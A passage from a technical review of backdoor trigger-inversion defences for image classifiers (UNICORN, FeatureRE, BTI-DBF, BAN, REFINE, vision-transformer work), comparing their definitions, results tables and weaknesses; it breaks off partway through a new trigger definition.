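An attacker needs the backdoored network to recognise ordinary images accurately, so its activations must carry information about their content. The attacker also needs it to give the target label whenever the trigger is present, so that content must then no longer affect the predicted label. Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on one network with a patch backdoor. They worked out the compromised activations, replaced the benign ones with those of 100 random clean images, and still got the target label 95.32% of the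 time. This supports the assumption for patches, but they report no such test for warps or filters.

Researchers knew of other signs of a backdoor inside a network, such as unusually short paths between its early and late layers. Wang and colleagues chose disentanglement partly because it is faster to compute. Extracting the path structure took 373 seconds for one network, and the search would have to repeat this at every step, whereas computing the disentanglement loss took 0.36 seconds. With disentanglement, the whole search takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

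### Results on eight attacks

The table compares ASR-Inv for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with ten clean images per class. The third column gives the best result among four older methods: Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, TABOR and a method that favours triggers in one connected piece.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | Best older method | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.40% | 94.57% | 99.61% |
| Blended overlay | 90.75% | 91.74% | 99.74% |
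| Sinusoid (SIG) | 89.69% | 91.32% | 99.17% |
| 1977 filter | 63.63% | 69.94% | 96.54% |
| Kelvin filter | 67.46% | 67.46% | 94.57% |
| Moon filter | 73.93% | 73.93% | 97.50% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 61.90% | 64.86% | 99.95% |
| Colour quantisation (BppAttack) | 55.83% | 60.18% | 99.33% |

UNICORN gains a few points on the attacks in pixel space and 24 to 39 points on the other attacks. Wang and colleagues then tested it on nine network designs, using CIFAR-10 and a 200-class part of ImageNet, for a total of 88 combinations of network, dataset and attack. The average ASR-Inv was 96.37% for pixel space, 96.55% for signal space, 95.55% for feature space and 93.92% for numerical space. Their headline figure of 95.60% is the mean of these four averages. It also appears in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the US government programme that helped fund the work.

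The lowest result was 82.29%, for quantisation on a small architecture designed for phones. Five of the 88 combinations fell below 90%, UNICORN's threshold for declaring a network backdoored, so a defender would have missed the backdoor in those cases.

Wang and colleagues also tested the search on an encoder with a white-square backdoor. An encoder turns images into lists of features without assigning labels, and other people then build classifiers on it. Instead of a target label, they used one reference image of the target class and searched for a trigger that moved other images' features close to that image's features. In classifiers built on the encoder, the inverted trigger worked on 97.01% of images on average, against 97.87% for the real one. This extends the search to a new kind of model, but a white square does not test φ.

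### Whether the search found the real trigger

An inverted trigger can work without resembling the attacker's. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) treats these as separate requirements, calling a trigger "successful" if it works and "faithful" if it resembles the attacker's. Faithfulness matters to a defender who wants to clean incoming images. *REFINE* (2025) describes a case in which a later inversion method returned a pattern very unlike the injected overlay, and the cleaning step that relied on it worked poorly.

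For patches, UNICORN's inverted triggers look faithful. The injected trigger was a yellow square in the upper right corner, and the inverted one had the same colour and appeared in the same corner. For filters, warps and quantisation, the search returned a change to the whole image, which is the right general kind of change, but the accuracy of a faint global change is much harder to judge by eye.

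In an appendix, Wang and colleagues fed EfficientNetB0, another network design, images with the injected trigger and images with the inverted trigger. They compared the activations in an intermediate layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The main results also include ASR-Inv for this network.

| Attack | ASR-Inv | Similarity to the injected trigger's activations |
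|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.95% | 0.88 |
| 1977 filter | 92.42% | 0.72 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 85.93% | 0.80 |
| Colour quantisation (BppAttack) | 95.89% | 0.69 |

The two columns do not rank the attacks in the same order. The inverted trigger for quantisation had a success rate ten points higher than the one for the warp, but its activations were less like those of the real trigger. Four attacks on one network are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that similarity cannot be inferred from the success rate.

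The similarity figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. In the late layers of a network, images that will receive the same label tend to have similar activations, so two quite different triggers for "aeroplane" would probably score well above 0. Wang and colleagues do not report a score for an unrelated but successful trigger. Even a score of 1 would show only that the network represents the two triggers similarly, and they could still change the image in different ways.

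The appendix also shows that the result depends on settings a defender would have to guess. Lowering the mask limit from the default 10% of the transformed space to 1% reduced similarity for the patch from 0.88 to 0.46. Raising it to 20% reduced similarity to 0.80 for the patch and from 0.72 to 0.59 for the 1977 filter. The default was best in most cases, but finding this out requires comparing with the injected trigger. For a larger 9-by-9-pixel patch, a limit of 20% did slightly better than 10% (0.79 against 0.77). The number of clean images also matters. With two per class, similarity for the smaller patch was 0.70.

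Wang and colleagues tested whether a high ASR-Inv indicates a backdoor. For each of three attacks, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 networks and flagged a network if the inverted trigger for any label worked on more than 90% of images.

| Attack | UNICORN: backdoored networks flagged | UNICORN: clean networks flagged | UNICORN accuracy | Neural Cleanse accuracy | K-Arm accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
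| Patch | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| 1977 filter | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 97.5% | 52.5% | 50.0% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 92.5% | 67.5% | 72.5% |

UNICORN did by far the best on the filter and the warp, but K-Arm did better on patches. In the clean network that it flagged, UNICORN still found a trigger that worked on more than 90% of images. So a high ASR-Inv alone does not show that the search found the attacker's trigger, or that an attacker planted one.

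### What the definition excludes

Whether the definition excludes changes that are not backdoors depends on how one reads the condition φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x. Wang and colleagues state it for an input x in pixel space, so φ⁻¹ only has to undo φ on actual images. They do not examine what follows from this, so the arguments below, which rely only on the formula, are not theirs.

Let φ attach one extra number to the image, a 0, so that φ(x) = (x, 0). Let φ⁻¹ read that number and act on it:

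φ⁻¹(a, 0) = a
φ⁻¹(a, 1) = G(a),

where G is any function that turns images into images. Converting a clean image and converting it back returns the image, as the definition requires. Now choose a mask that covers only the extra number and a pattern that sets it to 1. The result is

F(x) = φ⁻¹(x, 1) = G(x).

Because G is arbitrary, the definition counts every possible change to an image as a trigger. It therefore covers every known attack, including the warp, the generated patch and the hidden string. But it also covers a G that computes new adversarial noise for each image, or one that replaces every photograph with a picture of an aeroplane.

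The construction also works without an extra number, so it applies to UNICORN's own search, where the two identical U-Nets imply that the transformed image has as many entries as the original. Let P divide every colour value by 3, so that the results lie between 0 and 85. Mixing a single entry half and half with 255 moves it to between 127.5 and 170, outside the range for clean images. Q can detect the shift and reverse it (144.2 must have come from a pixel of 100), so it can recover the whole image and return G of it. Real training may never find such a contrived solution, but the reconstruction limit allows it, because that limit applies only to clean images passed through P and then Q.

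The stricter reading requires φ and φ⁻¹ to undo each other in both directions, so that φ(φ⁻¹(u)) = u for every edited representation u. This rules out the construction above, because φ⁻¹(a, 1) is the image G(a), and φ maps G(a) to (G(a), 0) instead of back to (a, 1).

The stricter version does exclude things, as one can see by applying a trigger several times. Because φ now undoes φ⁻¹, each application starts exactly where the last one stopped, in the transformed space. An entry that begins at u is at

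t + (1 − m)ⁿ(u − t)

after n applications. With a mask of 0.3, its distance from t shrinks to 70% of the original, then 49%, then 34%. It approaches t and never turns back.

On the stricter reading, no choice of φ, m and t can describe a mirror flip. Flipping a picture twice restores it, so applying the formula twice would have to return every entry to its starting value. This can happen only if the entry's mask is 0 or the entry already equals t, and in both cases the first application doesn't change it either. The formula would therefore leave every picture unchanged, whereas a flip changes any picture that is not symmetrical.

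The same argument rules out a trigger that researchers have used. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors that respond to objects rotated by 15°, 30°, 45° or 90°. An attacker can turn a road sign on its post without adding anything to the sign or the photograph. Four 90° turns restore a square picture exactly, so the stricter definition excludes the 90° trigger for the same reason as the flip. The argument is not exact at the other angles, because rotation slightly blurs the picture and cuts off its corners.

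Shifting a picture sideways also cannot be written as a mask edit, but for a different reason. *BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a shift of 6 pixels to the right as one trigger and a rotation of 16° as another. Both worked on more than 99.5% of images, and Neural Cleanse returned only meaningless patterns for them. Suppose the shift fills the gap on the left with black. On a picture 32 pixels wide, one shift keeps 26 of the 32 columns, and six shifts leave only black. A mask cannot produce this gradual but complete loss. Where the mask is 1, an entry loses all its information in the first edit, and where the mask is smaller, some trace of the original remains no matter how many times the edit is repeated.

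Many edits that are not triggers still satisfy the stricter definition, because it admits any edit F that changes nothing when applied a second time. To see this, let φ(x) be the pair (F(x), x − F(x)), let φ⁻¹ add the two parts, and let the trigger set the second part to 0. Quantisation is such an edit, but so are turning a photograph black and white and painting an aeroplane over it.

The argument does not settle the case of WaNet, because its warp blurs the image slightly each time and repeating it would not normally restore the original. But the stricter reading still uses the wrong criterion, because what happens when an edit is repeated has no connection with whether an attacker trained a network to respond to it.

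### How much the constraints do

If the definition admits every change to an image, UNICORN can exclude changes only through its four limits and its 90% threshold. Of the limits, only visual similarity and disentanglement are much use for this. The reconstruction limit applies only to clean images. The mask limit was useful in Neural Cleanse, where a small mask meant that few pixels changed, but when φ is free to vary, editing a single entry in the transformed space can change the whole image.

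When Wang and colleagues removed the SSIM limit, the search returned images whose main content was hard to make out. The limit rules out painting an aeroplane over the picture, but it would almost certainly rule out a quarter turn too, because SSIM compares two pictures location by location. People would accept a quarter turn as a natural trigger, since a turned stop sign is still plainly a stop sign.

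Wang and colleagues tested disentanglement by removing it on EfficientNetB0.

| Attack | ASR-Inv without disentanglement | ASR-Inv with disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 68.08% | 98.95% |
| Blended overlay | 64.64% | 97.89% |
| Sinusoid (SIG) | 68.78% | 95.99% |
| 1977 filter | 63.20% | 92.42% |
| Kelvin filter | 55.42% | 95.54% |
| Moon filter | 70.50% | 91.41% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 58.82% | 85.93% |
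| Colour quantisation (BppAttack) | 70.54% | 95.89% |

They give the averages as 64.56% and 94.25%, although the eight figures in the first column actually average 65.00%.

Removing the disentanglement restriction makes the search less successful in the table, where success is measured on unseen images. On the clean images used in the search, the best trigger under fewer restrictions must be at least as good. But the two U-Nets have a great many adjustable weights and the defender has only 100 images, so the search can probably find changes that fool the network on those images and not on others. Disentanglement favors a trigger whose effect survives when the rest of the image changes, and such a trigger should also work on new images. The restriction may also keep the search from getting stuck on poor triggers. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

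Wang and colleagues also added disentanglement to Neural Cleanse, which has no φ, and tested the combination on the 1977 filter. Comparing this result with the earlier ones shows what disentanglement and φ each contribute.

| Search, on the 1977 filter | Network | ASR-Inv |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and pattern in pixels (Neural Cleanse) | ResNet18 | 63.63% |
| Neural Cleanse with disentanglement | ResNet18 | 70.35% |
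| UNICORN without disentanglement | EfficientNetB0 | 63.20% |
| UNICORN | EfficientNetB0 | 92.42% |
| UNICORN | ResNet18 | 96.54% |

The comparison crosses two network designs, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are clear. The big gain came from combining the wider definition with disentanglement. The wider definition alone gave no improvement over Neural Cleanse, and disentanglement alone added seven points but raised detection accuracy only from 52.5% to 55.0%. On patches, the wider definition alone may even make results worse. UNICORN without disentanglement reached 68%, while Neural Cleanse, which searches a much smaller set, reached 92% on the other network.

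An outside test suggests that UNICORN is also sensitive to how these limits are set. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared their own method with several others, including UNICORN. With the default settings, UNICORN's triggers could push any network to any label, and it flagged every network as backdoored, including clean ones. They then adjusted the thresholds, including those for mask size and visual similarity, and tested 20 networks for each combination of three designs and six conditions (no attack and five kinds of backdoor).

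After the adjustment, UNICORN still flagged a third of the clean networks (6, 6 and 8 of the 20 in each of the three designs). It flagged 243 of the 300 backdoored ones. In one design it flagged 8 of 20 networks with a quantisation backdoor and 8 of 20 clean ones, so its verdict did not distinguish the two groups. Its average accuracy was 78.61%, well above the 60.56% of Neural Cleanse, which missed most of the backdoors with warped, generated or quantised triggers but flagged no clean networks.

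Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which scored 97.22%, so they had less reason to look for UNICORN's best settings. Their defender also had 500 clean images, five times as many as in the UNICORN experiments, and more images may help the search find changes that work on any network. Still, one would expect their result from the construction with G. When the set of allowed changes includes everything, a clean network passes only if the limits stop the search from finding a change that makes it misclassify inputs, and limits that work for one group's networks may be too loose for another's.

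### Two accounts of what earlier work lacked

Wang and colleagues present their method as the result of getting the definition right, but they describe the earlier mistake in two ways. In the abstract on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, they write that the "fundamental reason" older methods fail is that existing work "does not formally define the trigger and the inversion problem". In the full paper's abstract, they write instead that existing work "does not consider the trigger's design space" when it formulates the inversion problem. The surrounding sentences are nearly the same in both versions.

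The change matters because the first statement is not true. Neural Cleanse had formally defined both, and UNICORN quotes its formula as the one most later methods rely on. The formula is precise but covers too few triggers, so even a search that follows it exactly will miss the ones it leaves out.

The second statement is better supported. The results for Neural Cleanse with disentanglement show that a better criterion does not help much when the allowed set contains nothing like the real trigger. But "consider the design space" is a weaker requirement than "formally define the trigger". Searching over a sufficiently general class of changes would meet it, without first defining precisely what makes a change a trigger.

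UNICORN may not need its formula. If P, Q, the mask and the pattern can together express any change to an image, so can a single U-Net that maps a clean image to an altered one. Wang and colleagues report no ablation that compares the two under the same limits on visual similarity and disentanglement. Such a comparison would show whether the division into φ, m and t helps. It might, since a fixed pattern pushes the search towards changes that are similar across images.

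Both abstracts credit the method's success to the formal account of triggers and to "the identified inner behaviors of backdoor models". The second, disentanglement, describes what happens in the network's activations when a trigger is present. It is not part of the definition, and it would apply equally to a sticker, a warp or a rotated sign. FeatureRE, an earlier method from the same group, had already applied the mask and the pattern to those activations instead of to the input.

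## The trigger as a change in internal features

A definition can also describe what a trigger does inside the network without specifying how it edits the input. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach in FeatureRE, the predecessor of UNICORN.

### A plane that triggered images share

Like UNICORN's disentanglement test, FeatureRE cuts the network in two, by default at the last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image x into a list of activations, a = A(x), and the second part, B, turns that list into label scores. For a CIFAR-10 image, ResNet18 has 8,192 activations at the cut.

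To see what triggers do at this point, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including a patch, a colour filter, a warp, a sinusoid and generated patches. In each network, they used SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer, to select the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. They then plotted images in three dimensions, with two axes showing the main differences among clean images and the height showing the overall size of the selected neurons' activations. Unlike the clean images, most triggered images lay at about the same height.

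They concluded that a trigger pushes a few neurons to nearly fixed values while the others go on describing the picture. Triggered images then lie close to the set

H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t},

where the mask m selects neurons and the pattern t gives their values. Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane, although strictly a hyperplane imposes one condition and H imposes one for every neuron in the mask.

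The plot only partly supports this. Its height is the Euclidean length of a list of activations, so equal heights do not prove equal activations. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. Plotting an ordinary class as well, with neurons selected in the same way, would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the trigger and how much from the shared label.

### An example with four neurons

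Suppose the layer has four neurons and the network sorts inputs into three classes. The score for "cat" is the activation of neuron 1, the score for "truck" is the activation of neuron 2, and the score for "aeroplane" is the activation of neuron 4 plus twice the activation of neuron 3. The attacker's target class is "aeroplane".

| Image | Activations | Cat | Truck | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
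| Cat | (8, 1, 0, 1) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | (0, 7, 1, 2) | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Cat with trigger | (6, 1, 8.9, 1) | 6 | 1 | 18.8 |
| Truck with trigger | (1, 5, 9.1, 2) | 1 | 5 | 20.2 |

With the trigger, neuron 3 is always close to 9, while the other neurons still differ between the cat and the truck. The mask is therefore (0, 0, 1, 0), the pattern has a 9 in third place, and H contains every list whose third entry is 9. Setting neuron 3 to 9 in the clean truck's activations gives (0, 7, 9, 2), and the network outputs "aeroplane" by a score of 20 to 7.

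Adversarial noise computed separately for each picture might raise neuron 3's value to 5 for the cat and 3 for the truck, just enough for the network to classify each as an "aeroplane". Their average, 4, would also work if written into both clean lists. But the two values have a standard deviation of 1, against 0.1 for the real trigger, so a limit on the spread excludes the noise. FeatureRE thus requires nearly the same internal values in every image, instead of the same pixels as Neural Cleanse did. A warp can meet this requirement even though its pixel changes vary.

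### How FeatureRE searches

The search adjusts a trigger function F, which is a U-Net, together with the mask m. For a guessed target label y, it minimises

The loss is L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y), where a = A(x) and t is the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean images.

Three limits apply:

1. **Small input change.** The mean squared difference between F(x) and x must stay below 0.15, measured on preprocessed images.
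2. **Consistent features.** The selected activations of the altered images may have a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
3. **Small mask.** The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations, or about 410 of the 8,192 in ResNet18.

The search must compute t from altered images, because otherwise it could find internal values that no image would produce. Each step improves F first and then m. If overwriting the selected activations makes the network classify more than 80% of clean images as y, the method classifies the network as backdoored.

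This last test overwrites activations, so it does not measure the network's output on F(x) itself. F may also disturb the other 95% of the activations, and the network could then output a label other than the target. FeatureRE can therefore identify a backdoor correctly and still return a poor trigger.

Because a U-Net can express many edits, the definition covers patches, filters, warps and generated patches without a separate formula for each. It does not exclude natural backdoors, since a fixed pattern that nobody planted could also produce consistent activations. The limit on the input change, like UNICORN's SSIM limit, would probably rule out a 90-degree rotation of the image.

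### FeatureRE's results

Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on four datasets and, by their count, seven attacks, with ten clean images per class. The average detection accuracy of 93% comes from six of these settings, which cover four attacks and three datasets.

| Network and backdoor | FeatureRE | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, warp | 90% | 75% |
| Traffic signs, warp | 90% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 98% | 100% |
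| CIFAR-10, colour filter | 93% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 93% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, generated patch | 95% | 55% |

Half the networks in each setting were clean, so K-Arm's 50% accuracy on filter triggers means it missed every backdoor. In smaller tests, FeatureRE correctly classified 95% of networks for the sinusoid, 85% for a clean-label attack, and nine of ten networks for hidden strings (ISSBA) on 200 ImageNet classes.

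The defender can also use the mask to remove the backdoor. Reversing the sign of the selected activations cut the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. This is good evidence that the selected neurons carry the backdoor in those networks.

An attacker who controls training can weaken the method by discouraging separation between the trigger's features and the others. This reduced detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 94.34% to 87.36%, which a customer might notice.

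FeatureRE did worse when Xu, Liu and colleagues tested it for *BAN*. Its default settings failed even on patches, so they loosened the limits. Its accuracy then averaged 72.5% over three network designs. It detected only 5 of 20 quantisation backdoors in one design (VGG16) and flagged 10 of 60 clean networks. Wang and colleagues had reported accuracy of at least 90% as they varied each limit on generated-patch backdoors. Accuracy therefore seems insensitive to the exact limits on one group's networks, but the limits don't seem to carry over to another's.

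### Starting from the clean features

A defender has clean images but no triggered ones. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts with the features that the network needs for clean images and treats the remaining features as ones that may carry the backdoor. Its method, BTI-DBF, assumes no particular form for the trigger in either the pixels or the activations.

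In its first step, BTI-DBF looks for a mask m that minimises

L(B(m ⊙ A(x)), y) − L(B((1 − m) ⊙ A(x)), y),

where y is now the correct label of the clean image x. The first term is small when the selected features suffice for a correct answer. The second is subtracted, so the formula favours a mask that leaves behind features which give wrong answers. In the four-neuron network the result should be (1, 1, 0, 1), because neuron 3 contributes nothing to recognising cats and trucks.

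The second step trains a U-Net, G, that alters the image. It minimises

‖m ⊙ (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (A(x) − A(G(x)))‖, with ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ.

G should thus leave neurons 1, 2 and 4 unchanged and move neuron 3 as much as possible, using only a small change to the picture. The target label appears in neither formula, so the defender runs one search for the whole network, feeds the altered images back in, and notes the most common output label. On CIFAR-10 this took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN took.

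Xu, Huang and colleagues argue that FeatureRE and UNICORN return triggers unlike the attacker's, even when one compares activations instead of pixels. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks per attack, each with a different target label, and ran every method five times on each network. The table gives the distance between the activations of images with the inverted trigger and images with the injected trigger, then how often the images with the inverted trigger revealed the correct target label.

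| Backdoor | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.20, 100% | 22.52, 82% | 18.34, 100% | 7.81, 100% |
| Blended overlay | 6.49, 100% | 33.10, 92% | 2.19, 96% | 1.79, 100% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.41, 16% | 0.85, 18% | 0.50, 86% | 0.15, 100% |
| Generated patch | 0.09, 18% | 0.13, 22% | 0.09, 18% | 0.03, 100% |
| Colour quantisation | 11.75, 16% | 11.79, 16% | 12.38, 34% | 6.38, 98% |

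The percentages are the stronger evidence because random guessing among ten classes would find the target 10% of the time, and FeatureRE's altered images did little better on warps, generated patches and quantisation. This is consistent with the gap in FeatureRE's final test, which never feeds the altered images to the network.

The distances are harder to interpret. On the warp, Neural Cleanse came closer to the real trigger than UNICORN (0.41 against 0.50) but found the correct target far less often. Xu, Huang and colleagues noticed such cases and left them for later work. The comparison also lacks a baseline. If a search changed nothing, its score would be the distance between a clean image and its triggered copy, which could be small for a subtle trigger.

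Without its first step, BTI-DBF found the correct target only 22% to 68% of the time, depending on the attack. To repair the network, the defender retrains it on images altered by G, with their correct labels. Across 16 combinations of attack and dataset, this brought the injected trigger's success rate below 10%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than five percentage points. One round of inversion and retraining was often not enough. On the CIFAR-10 quantisation backdoor, the attack still worked 42.31% of the time after one round and 5.02% after five. One inverted trigger evidently did not account for everything the backdoor responded to.

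### When the mask selects everything

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in BTI-DBF's first formula. If the mask is 1 everywhere, the network keeps all its features and answers correctly, so the first term is small. The remainder is then all zeros, so the network can recognise nothing from it and the second term is large. A full mask therefore scores very well without separating anything. In the four-neuron example, (1, 1, 1, 1) would score about as well as (1, 1, 0, 1), and the second step would have no neurons left to move.

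This happened in their measurements. In one example, the mask summed to 8,189 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remainder was 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, which is the loss of a network that gives ten classes equal probability.

They repaired the formula by adding a penalty on mask size, λ|m|. The table shows how many of 20 ResNet18 networks each version flagged as backdoored, along with the results for their own detector, BAN.

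| Networks | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended overlay | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Generated patch | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour quantisation | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The figures for patches and overlays are far below those in the original BTI-DBF paper, which reports finding the target every time. That paper tested whether the method could find the target of a network known to be backdoored, while these figures measure whether it could detect a backdoor at all, but this difference hardly explains a drop from 100% to 0%.

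The penalty improves detection but does not cleanly separate benign features from backdoor features. In a patch network, it shrank the mask from 8,054 to 2,259. The loss on clean images was then 0.21 with the selected features and 0.26 with the rest. The network could recognise clean images using either set, so the unselected features were not specific to the backdoor. The outcome also depends sharply on λ. In one series of runs, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the mask from 7,898 to 597. The loss on clean images was then lower with the supposed backdoor features (0.23) than with the supposedly benign ones (0.99). Xu, Liu and colleagues used 0.75.

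BAN disturbs the network rather than searching for a trigger. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1 (within 0.3 for CIFAR-10), chosen to cause as many errors on clean images as possible. In a clean network, the errors spread over many labels. In a backdoored one, they tend to fall on the target label, because the disturbance also excites the neurons that link the trigger to that label. BAN then applies the penalised mask and passes on only the features outside it, which strengthens the effect. It flags the network if the predictions concentrate on one label. BAN flagged none of the 60 clean networks in the three designs, and a scan of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 took 56 seconds. The defender learns that there is a backdoor and which label it targets, but does not get a trigger to look for in images.

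The same experiments suggest a drawback of defining triggers by their internal effect, because a patch that is easy to describe in pixels can be harder to pick out inside the network. Of 60 networks with a patch backdoor, Neural Cleanse detected 56, the repaired BTI-DBF 53, UNICORN 49 and FeatureRE 46. Of 60 networks with a generated-patch backdoor, Neural Cleanse detected none, FeatureRE 37 and the repaired BTI-DBF 54. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that patches leave weaker traces in the late activations than warps or generated patches do, so methods that look for prominent features can miss them.

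### Giving up on inversion

Three of the five people who wrote BTI-DBF later co-wrote *REFINE*, which argues against relying on inversion at all. *REFINE* tests the version of BTI-DBF that cleans incoming images, in which a second U-Net learns to undo the changes made by G and the defender passes every image through it. On CIFAR-10, the patch then worked only 5.60% of the time, but the overlay still worked 61.52% of the time. The original paper gives 1.00% for an overlay of the same strength. One difference between the tests is the overlaid picture, which was random noise in the original and Hello Kitty in *REFINE*. The *BAN* experiments also suggest that BTI-DBF is weak against overlays, since a noise overlay at twice the strength used in these two tests still worked every time after repair with BTI-DBF.

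*REFINE*'s explanation is that inversion often finds "pseudo-triggers", changes that exploit the network's general sensitivity to adversarial noise. A cleaning network trained on them may damage a picture's ordinary content and leave the real trigger in place. BTI-DBF's second formula allows pseudo-triggers because it rewards any small change that moves the leftover features, regardless of why the network has them.

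The alternative in *REFINE* needs no description of the trigger. It fixes a random reshuffling of the labels, for example reading every "ship" as "cat", and trains a U-Net to alter clean images of cats so that the backdoored network classifies them as ships. Because the network's output has to change, the U-Net must alter each image heavily, which also destroys triggers. The attack success rate stayed below 3% for seven attacks on each of two datasets. Without the reshuffling, the U-Net could leave images largely unchanged, and a patch trigger still worked 70.76% of the time. But the defender never learns whether the network had a backdoor, and has to alter every image for as long as the network is in use.

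### What the definitions still assume

BTI-DBF assigns no form to the trigger, but it shares three assumptions with FeatureRE.

If a trigger is defined as something that moves the features not used to recognize clean inputs, then whether something counts as a trigger depends on the layer where those features are measured. FeatureRE's average accuracy rose from 86.5% when ResNet18 was split at the ninth convolutional layer to 94.75% when it was split at the last. BTI-DBF is much more sensitive to the choice of layer. For generated patches, it found the correct target 100% of the time at the last layer but only 16% at the fifteenth and 8% at the thirteenth.

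Both methods also assume that the backdoor's features are separable from the rest. Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and tested two attacks designed to make those features harder to separate. Their defences still held the success rate below 6%. In the *REFINE* tests, however, a related attack kept a success rate of 45.99% on CIFAR-10 and 93.35% on a subset of ImageNet.

The remaining assumption is that the trigger changes the picture only slightly. Without a limit on the change, G could move the leftover features by adding a new object, so the methods still have to restrict which edits are allowed, and they do this with a single number, τ. BTI-DBF worked best with τ between 0.2 and 0.3 and could do worse outside that range.

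### Vision transformers

Nearly all this evidence comes from convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbouring regions. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square tiles and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, several attention heads move information between the tokens, and an extra token usually collects the information used for the final output. In a 2025 survey of 183 papers on defences, Abad and colleagues found that most used ResNets, and they describe vision transformers as "largely unexplored". They also tested 16 defences, including UNICORN and BAN, and found that success depended strongly on both the architecture and the dataset.

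Xu, Huang and colleagues tested BTI-DBF on a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It found the correct target in 88% of trials for the warp attack and at least 98% for four other attacks. The results in *REFINE* were less consistent. The table shows how often each trigger still worked on CIFAR-10 after BTI-DBF cleaned the images.

| Trigger | ResNet18 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | Vision transformer |
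|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5.60% | 4.44% | 2.76% | 6.84% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 4.37% | 2.91% | 0.86% | 4.17% |
| Blended overlay | 61.52% | 36.97% | 74.51% | 98.67% |
| Rotation (BATT) | 4.80% | 13.13% | 3.63% | 98.73% |

The defence still worked against patches and warps in the transformer, but it did worse against the overlay and failed entirely against the rotation, which it had handled with little trouble in the convolutional networks. The transformer classified only 66% to 69% of clean images correctly, so these results may not hold for a well-trained transformer.

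Xu, Liu and colleagues tested a Swin transformer, which restricts attention to local windows, and found that patch and overlay triggers still worked almost every time after repair with BTI-DBF. BAN detected all the backdoored Swin networks.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček et al., 2026) offers a reason why masks over neurons may suit transformers poorly. A feature in a transformer can be a direction, meaning a fixed combination of many neurons, rather than a single neuron. Suppose that a clean cat image gives two neurons the values (2, −2), a clean truck image gives (−1, 1), and the trigger adds 3 to both neurons. The triggered images then give (5, 1) and (2, 4). Neither neuron has the same value in both triggered images, so FeatureRE's mask has no fixed value to select. Yet the two values sum to 6 for both triggered images and 0 for both clean ones. The triggered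 images therefore share a plane, but FeatureRE's formula cannot describe it because it only fixes neurons one at a time.

To look for such directions, Karayalçin and colleagues took clean images and the same images with the trigger, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They report results for 33 backdoored vision transformers whose attacks worked at least 90% of the time. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images made the models assign 93.7% of those images to the target label. Removing the direction from the weights cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one attack that survived was a blended overlay on a 100-class dataset. These results support the assumption that backdoor features are separable in transformers too, provided the definition allows directions.

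The results are evidence against relying on one layer for every trigger. For warps, colour quantisation and hidden strings, the direction reached the extra token in earlier layers than for fixed patches and overlays. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that the network can detect a faint distortion separately in each tile, but has to combine the parts of a fixed picture, which looks different in every tile. *DetectViT* (2026) describes a similar difference in attention. A prominent local trigger captures all the heads fully, while a faint trigger spread over the image captures some fully and others only in part.

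How a network is trained may also affect whether its backdoor is separate from its ordinary knowledge. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) argues that the two are separate from the start when an attacker fine-tunes a clean, pre-trained transformer on poisoned data. Its defence reduced a patch attack's success rate to about 1% or less in transformers of three sizes. That result covers only patches, but separation may be easier to find in fine-tuned transformers, which are common, than in networks trained from scratch.

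None of this yet gives a defender an inversion method. Karayalçin and colleagues computed their directions from pairs of clean and triggered images, so they had to know the trigger beforehand. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to search for the direction and the input change together, as FeatureRE does for neurons and the input change.

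## The trigger as any small change that works

The definitions so far specify how a trigger edits the picture or what it does inside the network. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, specify neither. Given a network f, a distance d between images and a target label y, they call a function F a trigger if

(i) d(F(x), x) ≤ ε₁ and
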